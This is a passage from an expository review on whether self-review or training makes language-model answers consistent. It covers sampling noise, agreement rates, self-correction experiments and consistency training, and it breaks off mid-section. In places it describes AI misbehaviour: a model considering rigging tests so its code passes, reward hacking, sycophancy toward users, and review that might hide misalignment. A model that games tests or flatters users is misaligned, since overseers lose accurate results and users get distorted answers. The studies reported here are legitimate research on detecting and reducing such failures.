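# Self-review, training and the consistency of language model reasoning

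## What consistency means, and what is being compared

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning often includes explicit review, in which the model goes back over a step or result it has already written and keeps or changes it. It is hard to tell whether explicit review makes answers more consistent, because the same models have also been heavily trained, and training can make answers more consistent without any review.

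Consistency here means the degree to which a model gives the same or compatible answers when the answer should not change. It differs from correctness, and improving one does not necessarily improve the other. Most published studies of self-review measure only correctness.

### How a model arrives at an answer

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls the draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. In effect, a temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Two tokens with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 keep those probabilities at temperature 1 and move to about 0.84 and 0.16 at temperature 0.5. At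 temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Each token becomes part of the text on which the next prediction depends, so one different draw early on can make the rest of two runs differ.

Even with greedy decoding, runs can differ, because computers round numbers and the sum of several rounded numbers depends on the order of addition. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. In one example, one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two texts diverged at that word. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, or about three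 of the test's 30 problems. The variation disappeared with more precise 32-bit arithmetic.

Users of an online service cannot control hardware noise. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the developers of a program for running models, identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source. The server processes one person's request in a batch with other people's, and the size of the batch changes the order in which numbers are added. The noise mostly changes choices that were already close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a significant effect on token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible one near 0 or 1.

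A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working on a question, before its final answer. A candidate answer is an answer that the model reaches in the trace and may still revise. The software samples the trace one token at a time, so two runs on the same question usually produce different traces, and the final answer depends on the trace.

Training sets the probabilities, starting with a stage in which the model learns to continue text from a very large collection of documents. At that stage it answers questions poorly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name and then drifts into internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until it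 gives high probability to example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward scores them, and the weights shift to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward may come from a second model that imitates human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, describes a very pure case of such training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, its model R1-Zero wrote 16 answers, and training made each answer more or less likely according to how its reward compared with the group's average. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When such training succeeds on a question, it concentrates probability on one answer, so separate runs agree more often. Neither method aims at consistency directly. Pres, Li and colleagues object in *Position* (2026) that both methods score each answer on its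 own, without scoring how answers to related questions fit together. A trained disposition is any tendency that training leaves fixed in the weights and that shows even when the model writes no review.

### Four kinds of consistency

The simplest kind of consistency is between repeated runs with the same model, question and wording. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) study agents, which are models that act through tools such as browsers and databases. They imagine an airline's agent that, given the same order and the same policy, approves a refund on three attempts and denies it on two. They ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it, and still found only modest consistency in whether an agent succeeded.

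A model is consistent between paraphrases if it gives the same answer when only the wording changes. A traveller who asks to leave "Friday AM" should get the same flight as one who asks to leave "Friday morning". In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on sets of paraphrases, using automatic filters to check that the meaning stayed the same and greedy decoding to avoid differences caused by random sampling. One small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, scored 16.9% on a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and its majority verdict across the paraphrases also scored 16.9%. The scores matched because gains and losses cancelled out, but the two verdicts (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed on 23% of the questions.

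Answers to logically related questions should fit together, but they need not be the same. Pres and colleagues use the example statement that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan. A model that has learned to label this statement true should label as false the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. The first statement is in fact wrong, but the example still works because consistency depends on whether the answers fit together, not on whether they are true.

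The last kind is consistency between framings or contexts, where the task stays the same but something irrelevant around it changes. Sycophancy is the familiar failure, as when a model comments more warmly on an essay because the user has said they like it. Each reply may look reasonable by itself, so the fault appears only when someone compares them.

These kinds of consistency can move in opposite directions, so a finding about one is weak evidence about another. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), language models took a graduate economics exam in five waves, and some versions of the tasks contained an irrelevant passage. Models with no reasoning mode gave the same final answer across waves slightly more often when the passage was there, because it diverted them to the same answer. The net rise was about 0.017 on the study's consistency score. Models that reason by default were slightly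 less consistent across waves when the passage was there, and their reasoning did not reduce the accuracy lost to the passage.

### The agreement rate

For repeated runs there is a natural number to use. The agreement rate is the chance that two independent runs on the same question give the same answer. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability p₁, another with probability p₂, and so on. Both runs land on the first answer with probability p₁ × p₁, and summing over all the answers gives:

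agreement rate = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

The imagined refund agent, which gives its two answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, has an agreement rate of 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. With two possible answers, the rate can't fall below 0.5. Faghih and colleagues use one minus the same sum, which is the chance that two draws disagree, but they sample paraphrases, whereas a run-to-run study samples runs.

Now take two models that are both 70% accurate on a set of yes/no questions. The variable model is right with probability 0.7 on every question, so its agreement rate is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. The fixed model is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. It gives the same answer every time it is asked a given question, so its agreement rate is 1.0, even though its accuracy is the same as the variable model's. Rabanser and colleagues draw the same contrast at 60% accuracy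 and point out that the fixed pattern is far easier to manage, since someone can find the tasks the model fails and stop using the model for them.

Any model with 70% accuracy on yes/no questions falls between the variable model and the fixed one. Its average agreement rate equals 0.58 plus twice the variance, across questions, of its chance of being right. That variance is zero for the variable model, which gives an agreement rate of 0.58, and 0.21 for the fixed model, which gives a rate of 1. Rabanser and colleagues report a rescaled version, (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task. With two possible outcomes, this equals twice the agreement rate, minus one, so the variable model would score 0.16 and the fixed model 1.

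Squaring the observed frequencies from a handful of runs biases the estimated rate upward. Over five runs, the variable model would average about 0.66 instead of 0.58. Using the share of matching pairs among the runs avoids this bias.

Other measures mix consistency with correctness. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) reports the share of brainteasers that a model gets right in every run. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had 80.3% accuracy and scored 74.0% on this stricter measure, while GPT-4o Mini had 39.7% and 24.0%. The gap between accuracy and the stricter score is informative, but the fixed model above would score only 70% despite never changing an answer. The score also falls as runs are added, so the variable model would score 34% with three runs and 3% with ten. It is unclear how many runs Tang's figures are based on, because the paper states ten runs per question but also 300 responses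 for 100 questions, which makes three.

### Consistent and wrong

A model that says yes to everything has an agreement rate of 1.0, whether or not its answers are correct. Real models can also be consistently wrong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from professional finance exams and a set of financial calculations. They varied each question in up to ten ways, including reordering the options, paraphrasing, translating and adding distracting text. Of 2,014 errors, 60% occurred where the model's answers were highly consistent across the variants. In 77.7% of those cases the model gave the identical wrong answer every time, so asking again would not have exposed the error.

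In their data, consistency is still some evidence of correctness. About 6% of the high-consistency observations were wrong, compared with about 34% of the low-consistency ones. Most errors are in the high-consistency group largely because it contains almost 90% of all observations.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found the same split in agents. It measured consistency by how many different sequences of actions an agent took on one task. Accuracy was 82–87% on tasks with at most two sequences and 41–65% on tasks with four or more. This pattern did not hold on hard tasks, where 52 of the 61 cases of consistent behavior were scored as wrong. Around 30% of those 52 were right answers in an unexpected form, so more than half of the 61 were still consistent and wrong. Review or training that raises the agreement rate may therefore make some errors more consistent as well as removing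 others.

### Two forms of review

Review can happen inside a single reasoning trace. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of that model's reasoning, reports that phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively" often mark it. DeepSeek's own report gives an example from the middle of training, in which the model is solving an equation with nested square roots. It squares both sides, expands the result into a fourth-degree polynomial, writes "wait" several times, and starts again from the original equation, without having been asked to check its work. The first attempt, the interruption and the second attempt form one continuous text that ends with the final answer.

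Review can also be a separate step after the model has finished its answer. A new prompt asks the model to criticise what it wrote and then produce a corrected version. A researcher can compare the two versions directly, whereas with review inside a trace, the researcher first has to find the candidate answer in running text. However, a request for criticism may itself push a model towards changing its answer, even if the answer was right.

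### Why "review or training" is not a clean choice

R1-Zero shows why the effects of self-review and training are hard to separate. DeepSeek rewarded only a correct final answer and the right format, and did not teach the model to check its work. Passages of reflection still became more common during training, and the use of "wait" jumped suddenly at one point. Training therefore produced the habit of reviewing. This reviewing may in turn account for some of what training achieved, because the answers that earned reward came at the end of traces that contained reviews. But the reward raises the probability of everything in a successful trace, including the useless parts, so the increase in reviewing is poor evidence that it helps.

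Critique-and-rewrite can also be used in training, so a model's reviews of its own output can change its weights. Pres and colleagues group self-critique with other methods that use a model's own judgements as a training signal.

It helps to separate three things. The first is the model's trained tendency to answer, meaning the probabilities it gives to different answers when it writes no review. The second is its trained tendency to review, meaning how readily, and in what circumstances, it starts re-examining its work. The third is the effect of the review text, meaning the change it causes in the answer probabilities while the weights stay the same.

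These comparisons are easy to confuse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question correctly 70% of the time without review and 80% of the time with it, and writes a review in a randomly chosen half of its runs. Its overall accuracy is 75%, and its agreement rate is 0.625. Further training then makes the model review in every run but changes nothing else. Accuracy rises to 80% and the agreement rate to 0.68. A researcher who compares the model before and after this training will measure the gain correctly and credit training. Another researcher, who blocks reviews in the new model, will correctly measure a drop in agreement to 0.58 and credit review.

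Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen 3, each with reasoning switched on and off. Long reasoning improved both accuracy and consistency across paraphrases, though considerable instability remained. Each model had the same weights in both modes, so a difference in training between two models cannot explain the result. But switching reasoning on adds an entire trace, with worked steps and first attempts as well as any review, and the comparison cannot show which of these made the answers more consistent.

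Such gains have three competing explanations. The review view is that answers become more consistent because the model rereads its work and corrects the errors that made its answers differ between runs. The training view is that training has already given the model a disposition to answer consistently, and the visible review adds little. The extra-attempts view is that review helps mainly by giving the model more tries at the question, so majority voting (sampling several independent answers and keeping the most common one) would help just as much.

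## The case that explicit review makes answers consistent

Seth Herd (2026) gives the fullest argument that explicit review makes answers consistent, starting from how people keep their own behavior consistent. In *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, Herd argues that language models produce "slop", or fluent but wrong text, partly because they lack skills people use to catch their own errors. Herd studied human thought for about 23 years using neural network models of the brain, and now works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

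These skills are metacognitive, meaning they concern one's own thinking. Adding two numbers is ordinary cognition, but the thought "better double-check that logic before answering" is metacognition. Herd holds that much of the skill is having such a thought at the right moment.

### From human self-control to model review

People fairly often feel an urge to shout at someone or punch them, but they usually don't act on it. Herd's explanation is that people have mechanisms for catching and inspecting suspect decisions before acting on them, and that these mechanisms do much to keep their ethical judgments consistent. People review bigger decisions for longer. For example, a researcher deciding whether to publish an idea that could make AI both safer and more powerful may spend hours estimating the effects, including some time asking how far a wish for recognition has biased the estimate.

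Herd thinks models already have such skills but use them poorly. The main evidence is *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta et al., 2025), which compared people thinking aloud with the reasoning traces of 18 models on the same problems. Herd reports that the people spent much more time thinking about their own thinking, while the models often rechecked claims they had already verified and narrowed their strategies on loosely structured problems, where more variety would have helped. Herd also cites Zhang and colleagues (2025, not the team that tested models on finance exams), who trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was correct. The classifiers worked fairly well, so the model's internal activity contains some information about its errors that the model does not fully use.

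On this argument, better skills would catch actions that the system would not "endorse on reflection". Suppose a model can't get its program to pass a set of automatic tests and starts to consider rigging them. A review at that point could show that rigging the tests goes against most of the model's training and instructions. Herd expects the benefit to go to systems that behave well on average but vary a lot in some contexts, so the prediction is about consistency between contexts. Herd does not deny that training matters, since the standard that the review applies comes from training. The remaining disagreement with the training view is about whether a trained standard governs behavior everywhere by itself, or only where an explicit step applies it to the decision.

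Herd has proposed several ways to build such steps into agents. A reviewer checks the agent's plan just before an action takes effect, such as a tool call or a change to the agent's stored goals or memories. The reviewer compares the plan with written principles and looks for new beliefs that would change what the goals mean, such as the belief that "person" covers every sentient being. The check can take longer when more is at stake. Herd thinks the reviewer should probably be a different model, or at least a fresh copy that has seen less of the preceding text, because a planner asked to confirm its own plan will usually do so.

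In thought management, the agent similarly checks from time to time whether its current line of thought still serves the goal. In deliberation, it compares several lines of thought on one question. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, is an early version of deliberation. Developers could install any of these through training or scripted prompts. Herd expects them to do so for commercial reasons, since the same checks save money and prevent embarrassing mistakes.

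Cognitive scientists make a related case in *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026). They call a system reliable if similar inputs yield similar outputs, which is close to consistency between paraphrases. They say a system may be unreliable because it uses a different strategy each time, or because it uses one strategy whose results are unstable. A monitoring process would check whether comparable situations call for different strategies, and would reject a strategy that gave excessively inconsistent results. Johnson and colleagues doubt that ordinary training is enough to produce such monitoring, because it scores a model's outputs and not the reasoning behind them. Their paper is an opinion article, and it offers a proposal to test more than evidence.

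Oblinger (2025) makes the boldest version of this case in *Deliberative Coherence*, conjecturing that a system will tend to act in line with its stated objectives if it understands itself well, can adapt how it reasons, and thinks thoroughly enough about what matters. Training would then set the system's defaults but not determine what it finally does. The conjecture holds only if deliberation brings up the relevant objective and the system's implicit biases are too weak to override the conclusion. Proponents of the training view would deny the second condition. Oblinger proposes testing the conjecture in invented worlds that no model has met in training, so that a model has to reason rather than recall.

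### How errors accumulate

A simpler argument for explicit review doesn't rely on comparing models with people. Small errors can occur at many points in a long chain of reasoning, and without a check, each one persists to the end.

Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and each step goes wrong with probability 0.02. The chance that every step is right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. If correct runs all reach the same answer and incorrect runs all reach different ones, two runs agree only when both are correct, so the agreement rate is about 0.13. If a review after each step repairs 80% of errors, the error rate per step falls to 0.004, the chance of a correct run rises to about 0.82, and the agreement rate rises to about 0.67.

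Review can also spoil a step that was right. If it does so with probability 0.01, the chance of a correct run falls back to about 0.50. At 0.02 it is about 0.30, which is worse than having no review. In general, if e is the error rate per step, d the share of errors that review repairs, and f the chance that it spoils a correct step, review helps only when:

e × d > (1 − e) × f

Nearly every step under review in this example is correct, so even a low rate of false alarms does a lot of damage.

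Supporters of review have reason to expect few false alarms because checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. Solving a satisfiability problem, for example, means setting each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. With 20 variables there are more than a million combinations to search, but checking a proposed one takes a single pass through the list. Many tasks have no such shortcut, so reviewing an answer may take as much work as producing it, with as many chances for error.

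### Recovery from inserted errors

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models correct errors inserted into their reasoning. Seven models each wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem. A separate model, Llama 3.1 405B, then introduced an error, for example by moving a decimal point, swapping multiplication for division, or changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5". The original model continued from the altered text as though it were its own unfinished answer, with no hint of the error. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5. After the solution reached an overtime rate of $15 an hour, Llama 3.3 70B wrote that the problem gives 1.2 and corrected the rate to $12.

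In a second condition, all the models continued from openings that another model had written, again with an error inserted. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Model | No inserted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
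| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

The three smallest models usually carried the error through to the end, while DeepSeek-R1 lost only about 7 points. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 still reached the right answer more than 40% of the time, although their developers did not present them as reasoning models. Silver and colleagues conclude that reasoning training amplifies an ability that strong models already have.

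The best evidence that explicit review makes answers consistent comes from QwQ. It recovered far more often from an error in its own opening than from one in another model's, even though its weights were the same in both conditions. Silver and colleagues read the completions and found that QwQ's usual self-questioning depended on the style of the opening. So a trained ability to recover was of little use when the review did not start. The unfamiliar opening may also have hurt QwQ in other ways, but the experiment could not measure this because it did not include unfamiliar openings without errors.

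The inserted errors were also fairly easy to catch, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge. Many contradicted the problem statement, which the models could still read. A model's own errors are ones its probabilities favored, and it may rate them just as likely on a second reading. Some models also corrected the inserted error without comment, so explicit review, in the sense used here, played no part in those recoveries.

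### Which tasks benefit from a second look

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions and then revise their answers without outside feedback, much as in the earlier method Self-Refine. They chose tasks in which review might help for different reasons. Satisfiability problems have hard constraints that a model can check. BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles, requires long chains of steps that a model can retrace. Word games such as Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words, often have no single right move, and a model can compare strategies when it reviews its answer.

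The gains were largest on problems with hard constraints. On satisfiability, Mistral Large rose from 35% to 65%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 76% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. On average, review removed about two thirds of the errors, and it turned right answers into wrong ones on at most 2.1% of the problems for any model. All five models also improved on the open-ended BBEH puzzles, with DeepSeek V3.1 gaining the most, from 35% to 47%. Only two of the five improved significantly on the multiple-choice puzzles. In the word games, gains were significant for 5 of 15 combinations of model and game. Claude Haiku's score at Codenames fell, and its review had replaced the clue in about 99% of turns.

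Two rates summarize what a review does. The retention rate is the chance that a correct answer stays correct, and the repair rate is the chance that a wrong answer becomes correct. On satisfiability, the counts reported by Stav and colleagues give Claude Haiku a retention rate of 100% and a repair rate of about 74%. On the multiple-choice puzzles, its retention rate was about 62% and its repair rate about 20%. Its accuracy there hardly moved, from 35% to 34.5%, but 26% of its answers switched between right and wrong, so the review harmed consistency between the first answer and the second.

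How easily an answer can be checked seems to explain a good part of the pattern. Two other language models rated the BBEH puzzle types on this, and their ratings correlated at 0.65 with the average gain from review. Ratings of how much reasoning a puzzle needs correlated at 0.54. On puzzle types that scored low on both, such as recommending a film, review tended to bring no gain or make results worse. The study did not include a condition in which models tried again without reviewing their first answer, so it can't separate the benefit of review from the benefit of a second try.

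### Repeated and trained review in hard mathematics

If one round of review helps a little, many rounds might help a lot. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, work out when this is true. They treat each round as a random move between two states, correct and incorrect, and assume that the chances stay the same from round to round and depend only on the latest solution. Write r for the repair rate and k for the retention rate. After many rounds, the chance that the solution is correct settles at:

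r / (r + 1 − k)

Over many rounds of review, the chance that the answer is correct settles above one half whenever a review is more likely to repair a wrong answer than to spoil a correct one, however small both chances are. If each review repairs a wrong answer 5% of the time and keeps a correct one 98% of the time, the long-run chance is about 71%. If the first answer is wrong, the chance of having a correct answer is 37% after ten rounds and about 70% after fifty.

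The formula does not include the first answer, so runs that start from different answers move towards the same odds of being right. Review can remove differences between runs in this way. But the same odds do not guarantee the same answer, because each run keeps moving between right and wrong. Two runs would agree only 51% to 59% of the time if each has a 71% chance of being right, depending on how much the wrong answers vary. High agreement requires a retention rate very close to 1.

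Liu and colleagues tried this on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The model had failed 9 of 60 AIME competition problems even with majority voting over 128 attempts. For each of these 9, they ran 64 separate chains of review and rewriting and took a majority vote over the last ten rounds, which gave the right answer on 5. One of the 5 took 80 rounds and about 10 million tokens. Across all 60 problems, the average accuracy of a single chain rose from 82.8% to 89.3% on the 2024 competition and from 74.4% to 83.4% on the 2025 competition.

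One of the five problems is to find the smallest possible sum of distances from a point to the corners of a pentagon. A solution put the minimum at about 74.37. The review calculated the sum at another point, got 70.07, and rejected the solution. One smaller value is enough to refute a claimed minimum, so checking the solution was much easier than solving the problem. The review's arithmetic was wrong, since the true sum at that point is about 71.8 and no point gives less than about 70.9. But 71.8 is still below 74.37, so the rejection was correct. The rewrite then reached the correct answer, though its argument contradicted itself.

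The model's verdicts were often worse than that. Liu and colleagues also tried a stricter procedure by Huang and Yang (2025), which accepts a solution after five passed checks in a row and gives up after ten failed ones. It solved only 2 of the 9 problems, because the model gave up too early or accepted wrong solutions. The looser procedure did better by ignoring the verdicts when deciding whether to stop, which is some evidence against the idea that review works by reliably catching errors. The looser procedure's success also comes partly from the final vote, which can be right even when most chains are wrong, as long as the wrong answers differ from one another.

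These gains are in correctness, and the same review can make answers less consistent. If every run gives the same wrong answer and review corrects half of the runs, the agreement rate falls from 1.0 to about 0.5.

Training can improve the review itself. In *Double-Checker*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked two models derived from DeepSeek-R1 to criticize their own solutions. The smaller model's critiques were informative in 0% of cases and the larger model's in 8.5%. Both models already had the habit of writing "wait" and reconsidering, so a model can have that habit without being able to assess a finished solution. Xu and colleagues then trained the models on 1,730 examples, many of which contained a critique and, where the first answer was wrong, a successful correction. The critiques came from a stronger model, which was told whether each answer was right. After training, the smaller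 model had up to three rounds to critique and revise its answer, and stopped when it judged the answer correct.

Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 56.7% to 66.4%. A control model trained on the same questions without critiques reached only 57.1%, so practice on those questions explains little of the gain. On AIME 2025, the original model scored 43.7%, the control 43.3% and the full method 48.1%. The full method differs from the control in both its training and what it writes when answering, and this comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Herd takes the result as evidence that models can learn self-critique, and that ordinary reasoning training does not reliably teach it.

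### What supporters of review concede

A commenter on Herd's LessWrong post suggested that phrases like "But wait!" are so common in reasoning traces because a model has to write a token to record a decision and refer to it later. Herd agreed, and compared "wait" to the signal with which the brain's basal ganglia halt an action. But Herd added that models are still bad at combining several lines of thought and too prone to accept the second one even when it is worse. If that is right, a review can change an answer without improving it, and the answer depends on which line of thought came last. Herd argues that more thinking still seems to help on average, and that developers could add the further skill of weighing conflicting answers.

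Another commenter doubted that training could easily fix this. A model's weights do not change while it works on a task, so it can combine two approaches only by looking back at the text of both. Prompting has a mixed record. Kargupta and colleagues prompted models to use the kind of thinking that had helped most on each type of problem, and according to Herd, this lowered performance almost as often as it raised it.

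A third objection was that training on human approval rewards pleasing answers, so better metacognition might improve a model's code while barely changing how it talks to people. Herd accepted that the pressure towards flattery will remain, but replied that models will be worth more as replacements for human work than as conversation partners, and that such work needs correct answers more than pleasant ones.

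Herd also argues that even perfect review could only stabilize the values a system already has, not create good ones, and that better metacognition in a misaligned system "just makes it more consistently misaligned". Oblinger makes the same point about deliberative coherence, which ties a system to whatever objectives it holds. Herd adds that review could also hide misalignment, and so lead developers to put less effort into fixing it.

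## The case that training makes answers consistent

Supporters of the training view hold that training can make a model's first answer match the one careful review would produce. Ordinary training does this only indirectly, so much of the evidence comes from attempts to change how models are trained.

### What ordinary training leaves out

Pres and colleagues object that ordinary training scores each answer on its own. For example, two models might answer ten yes/no questions twice, once in plain wording and once with a user's opinion attached. The first model gets the same seven right both times. The second also gets seven right each time, but it misses three different questions the second time, so it contradicts itself on six of the ten. Both models give 14 correct answers out of 20, so a reward for correctness treats them alike.

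The difference would disappear if both models answered everything correctly, because correct answers to the same question agree. Pres and colleagues accept that consistency could emerge from ordinary training if the data covered enough cases. But they think developers have nearly used up the text they can easily collect, and sycophancy has persisted. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them.

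Their remedy is a consistency function, written φ, that scores several questions and answers together. It uses two relations. R states how the questions are related, and S states what must then be true of the answers. In the basic version:

φ = −1 if R holds and S does not; otherwise φ = 0

Training then tries to raise the average value of φ over answers that the model samples for itself:

E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)], with each answer yᵢ drawn from the model's probabilities for question xᵢ

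For sycophancy, R holds when two prompts ask the same thing but reveal different user preferences, and S holds when the two answers mean the same thing. A model that praises an essay only when the user likes it scores −1 on that pair of prompts.

The average of φ equals the agreement rate minus one when both prompts are the same question and S requires the same answer. With two framings, it equals the chance that the answers match, minus one. The refund agent, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, would score −0.48 even if the framing had no effect on it, so an objective aimed at sycophancy also penalizes variation between runs.

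A model that gave the same vague reply to everything would score perfectly on many consistency functions φ. Pres and colleagues therefore describe three ways to combine φ with an ordinary training objective. With a hard constraint, training considers only weights that satisfy the consistency requirement exactly and picks the best of these by the ordinary objective. A penalty term is less strict. Training maximizes the ordinary objective plus λ times the average of φ, where λ sets how much ordinary performance to give up for consistency. A projection moves the model towards the closest set of answer probabilities that meets the requirement.

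Projection, which replaces a model with the closest consistent one, has the most developed theory. If a model says yes with probability 0.9 to one wording of a question and 0.3 to another, the closest consistent model by squared distance says yes with probability 0.6 to both. If the correct answer is yes, an ideal model would say yes with probability 1 to both, and projection reduces the squared distance to that ideal from 0.1² + 0.7² = 0.50 to 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, prove that projection always brings an inconsistent model closer to a consistent ideal, for a broad family of distance measures. They present projection as the inverse of majority voting, which averages out a model's inconsistency when it answers but leaves the model unchanged.

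Even with this guarantee, the projection can make the model favor the wrong answer. If the correct answer is "yes" and the model gives it probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1 under two wordings, the projection changes both to 0.4. The squared distance from the correct answer falls from 0.90 to 0.72, but the model now leans towards "no" on both wordings, when before it leaned towards "yes" on one.

Someone also has to choose the relations and collect the related questions, so critics could say that this only replaces one difficult task with another. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two answers are consistent is easier than writing the right one, and that language models can do much of the judging. They leave open how often enforcing consistency would make a model too rigid on tasks where context should matter.

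### Training against irrelevant cues

The experiments predate this general theory. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Chua, Rees and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo reason through multiple-choice questions that contained no hint. They then added a remark to each question in which the user suggests a randomly chosen option, and trained the model to give its original reply anyway. The method needs no answer key because the training target is the model's own reply. They also trained a control model on its own replies to only the unaltered questions.

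The table shows how much more often each model chose a particular wrong option when a cue pointed to it, in percentage points. For "Are you sure?" and option order, it shows the percentage of answers that changed.

| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt shows the same question with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
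| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Flawed argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The effect fell by 86% for the trained cue and by an average of 37% for the eight others. It still fell by 30% for those eight when the training examples contained only direct answers, without worked reasoning.

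One test asked a model "Are you sure?", a mild request for review, after it had answered correctly. Training raised the share of answers the model kept from 50% to 83%, although the training included no such requests. This suggests that the effect of a review on an answer depends heavily on prior training.

Some of the biased reasoning would also be hard to catch by rereading because its steps are logically valid, though a check of the facts might expose it. In 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses to MMLU, a broad exam-style test, Chua and colleagues found biased reasoning that was logically valid and supported the final answer. Training reduced the share to 15.1%.

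*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to newer Google models. Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong suggestion 67.8% of the time before training and 79.5% after, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 86.0% to 89.2%. Accuracy on unaltered questions changed by about one point in each case. Gemini ran with its thinking mode off, so its gain did not depend on review in a long reasoning trace.

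They also tried a method that uses no answer text. It trains the model so that, on the final stretch of text that the two prompts share, its internal activity while reading the altered question matches its activity while reading the plain one. Gemma 2 27B rose from 70.4% to 82.4% with this method, compared with 80.0% with the first. Training can therefore remove a good part of this inconsistency before the model starts writing.

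Both methods copy whatever the model does on the plain question, including its faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave models a fault and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. They made models sycophantic by training them on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. The models then confirmed wrong answers too. In one set of 174 runs, only 25% reduced the sycophancy. The method based on internal activity raised it by 18.8 percentage points on average, and training on the model's own revised drafts raised it by 7.8. But the internal method cut reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a test without doing the intended task, by 55.2 points.

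Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens sycophancy because agreeing with the user is a uniform habit, but disrupts reward hacking because that behaviour takes many forms. They think their results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues because their models were already sycophantic, often even in replies to plain prompts. That explanation does not fit well with their example of a plain prompt, which asks for a greatest common divisor and gives the model no opinion to agree with. The increase in sycophancy was also close to zero in Llama models that had already been through instruction training, compared with 19.8 points in the versions without it. The danger therefore seems greatest when developers apply consistency training early.

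### Training revision into the first attempt

Consistency training makes answers to different prompts match. Another approach teaches a model to revise its answers, then to produce the revised answer directly. *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) did this in two phases, mainly with the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

In the first phase, the model answered 10,000 questions and a program checked the final answers. After a wrong answer, the researchers inserted the words "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over" and had the model continue. After a right one, they had it rephrase its solution. They kept about 6,000 revisions that ended with a correct answer and trained the model on two tasks. The first was to write the revision when given the first attempt. The second was to write the attempt, interruption and revision from the question alone, which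 teaches the model to interrupt itself.

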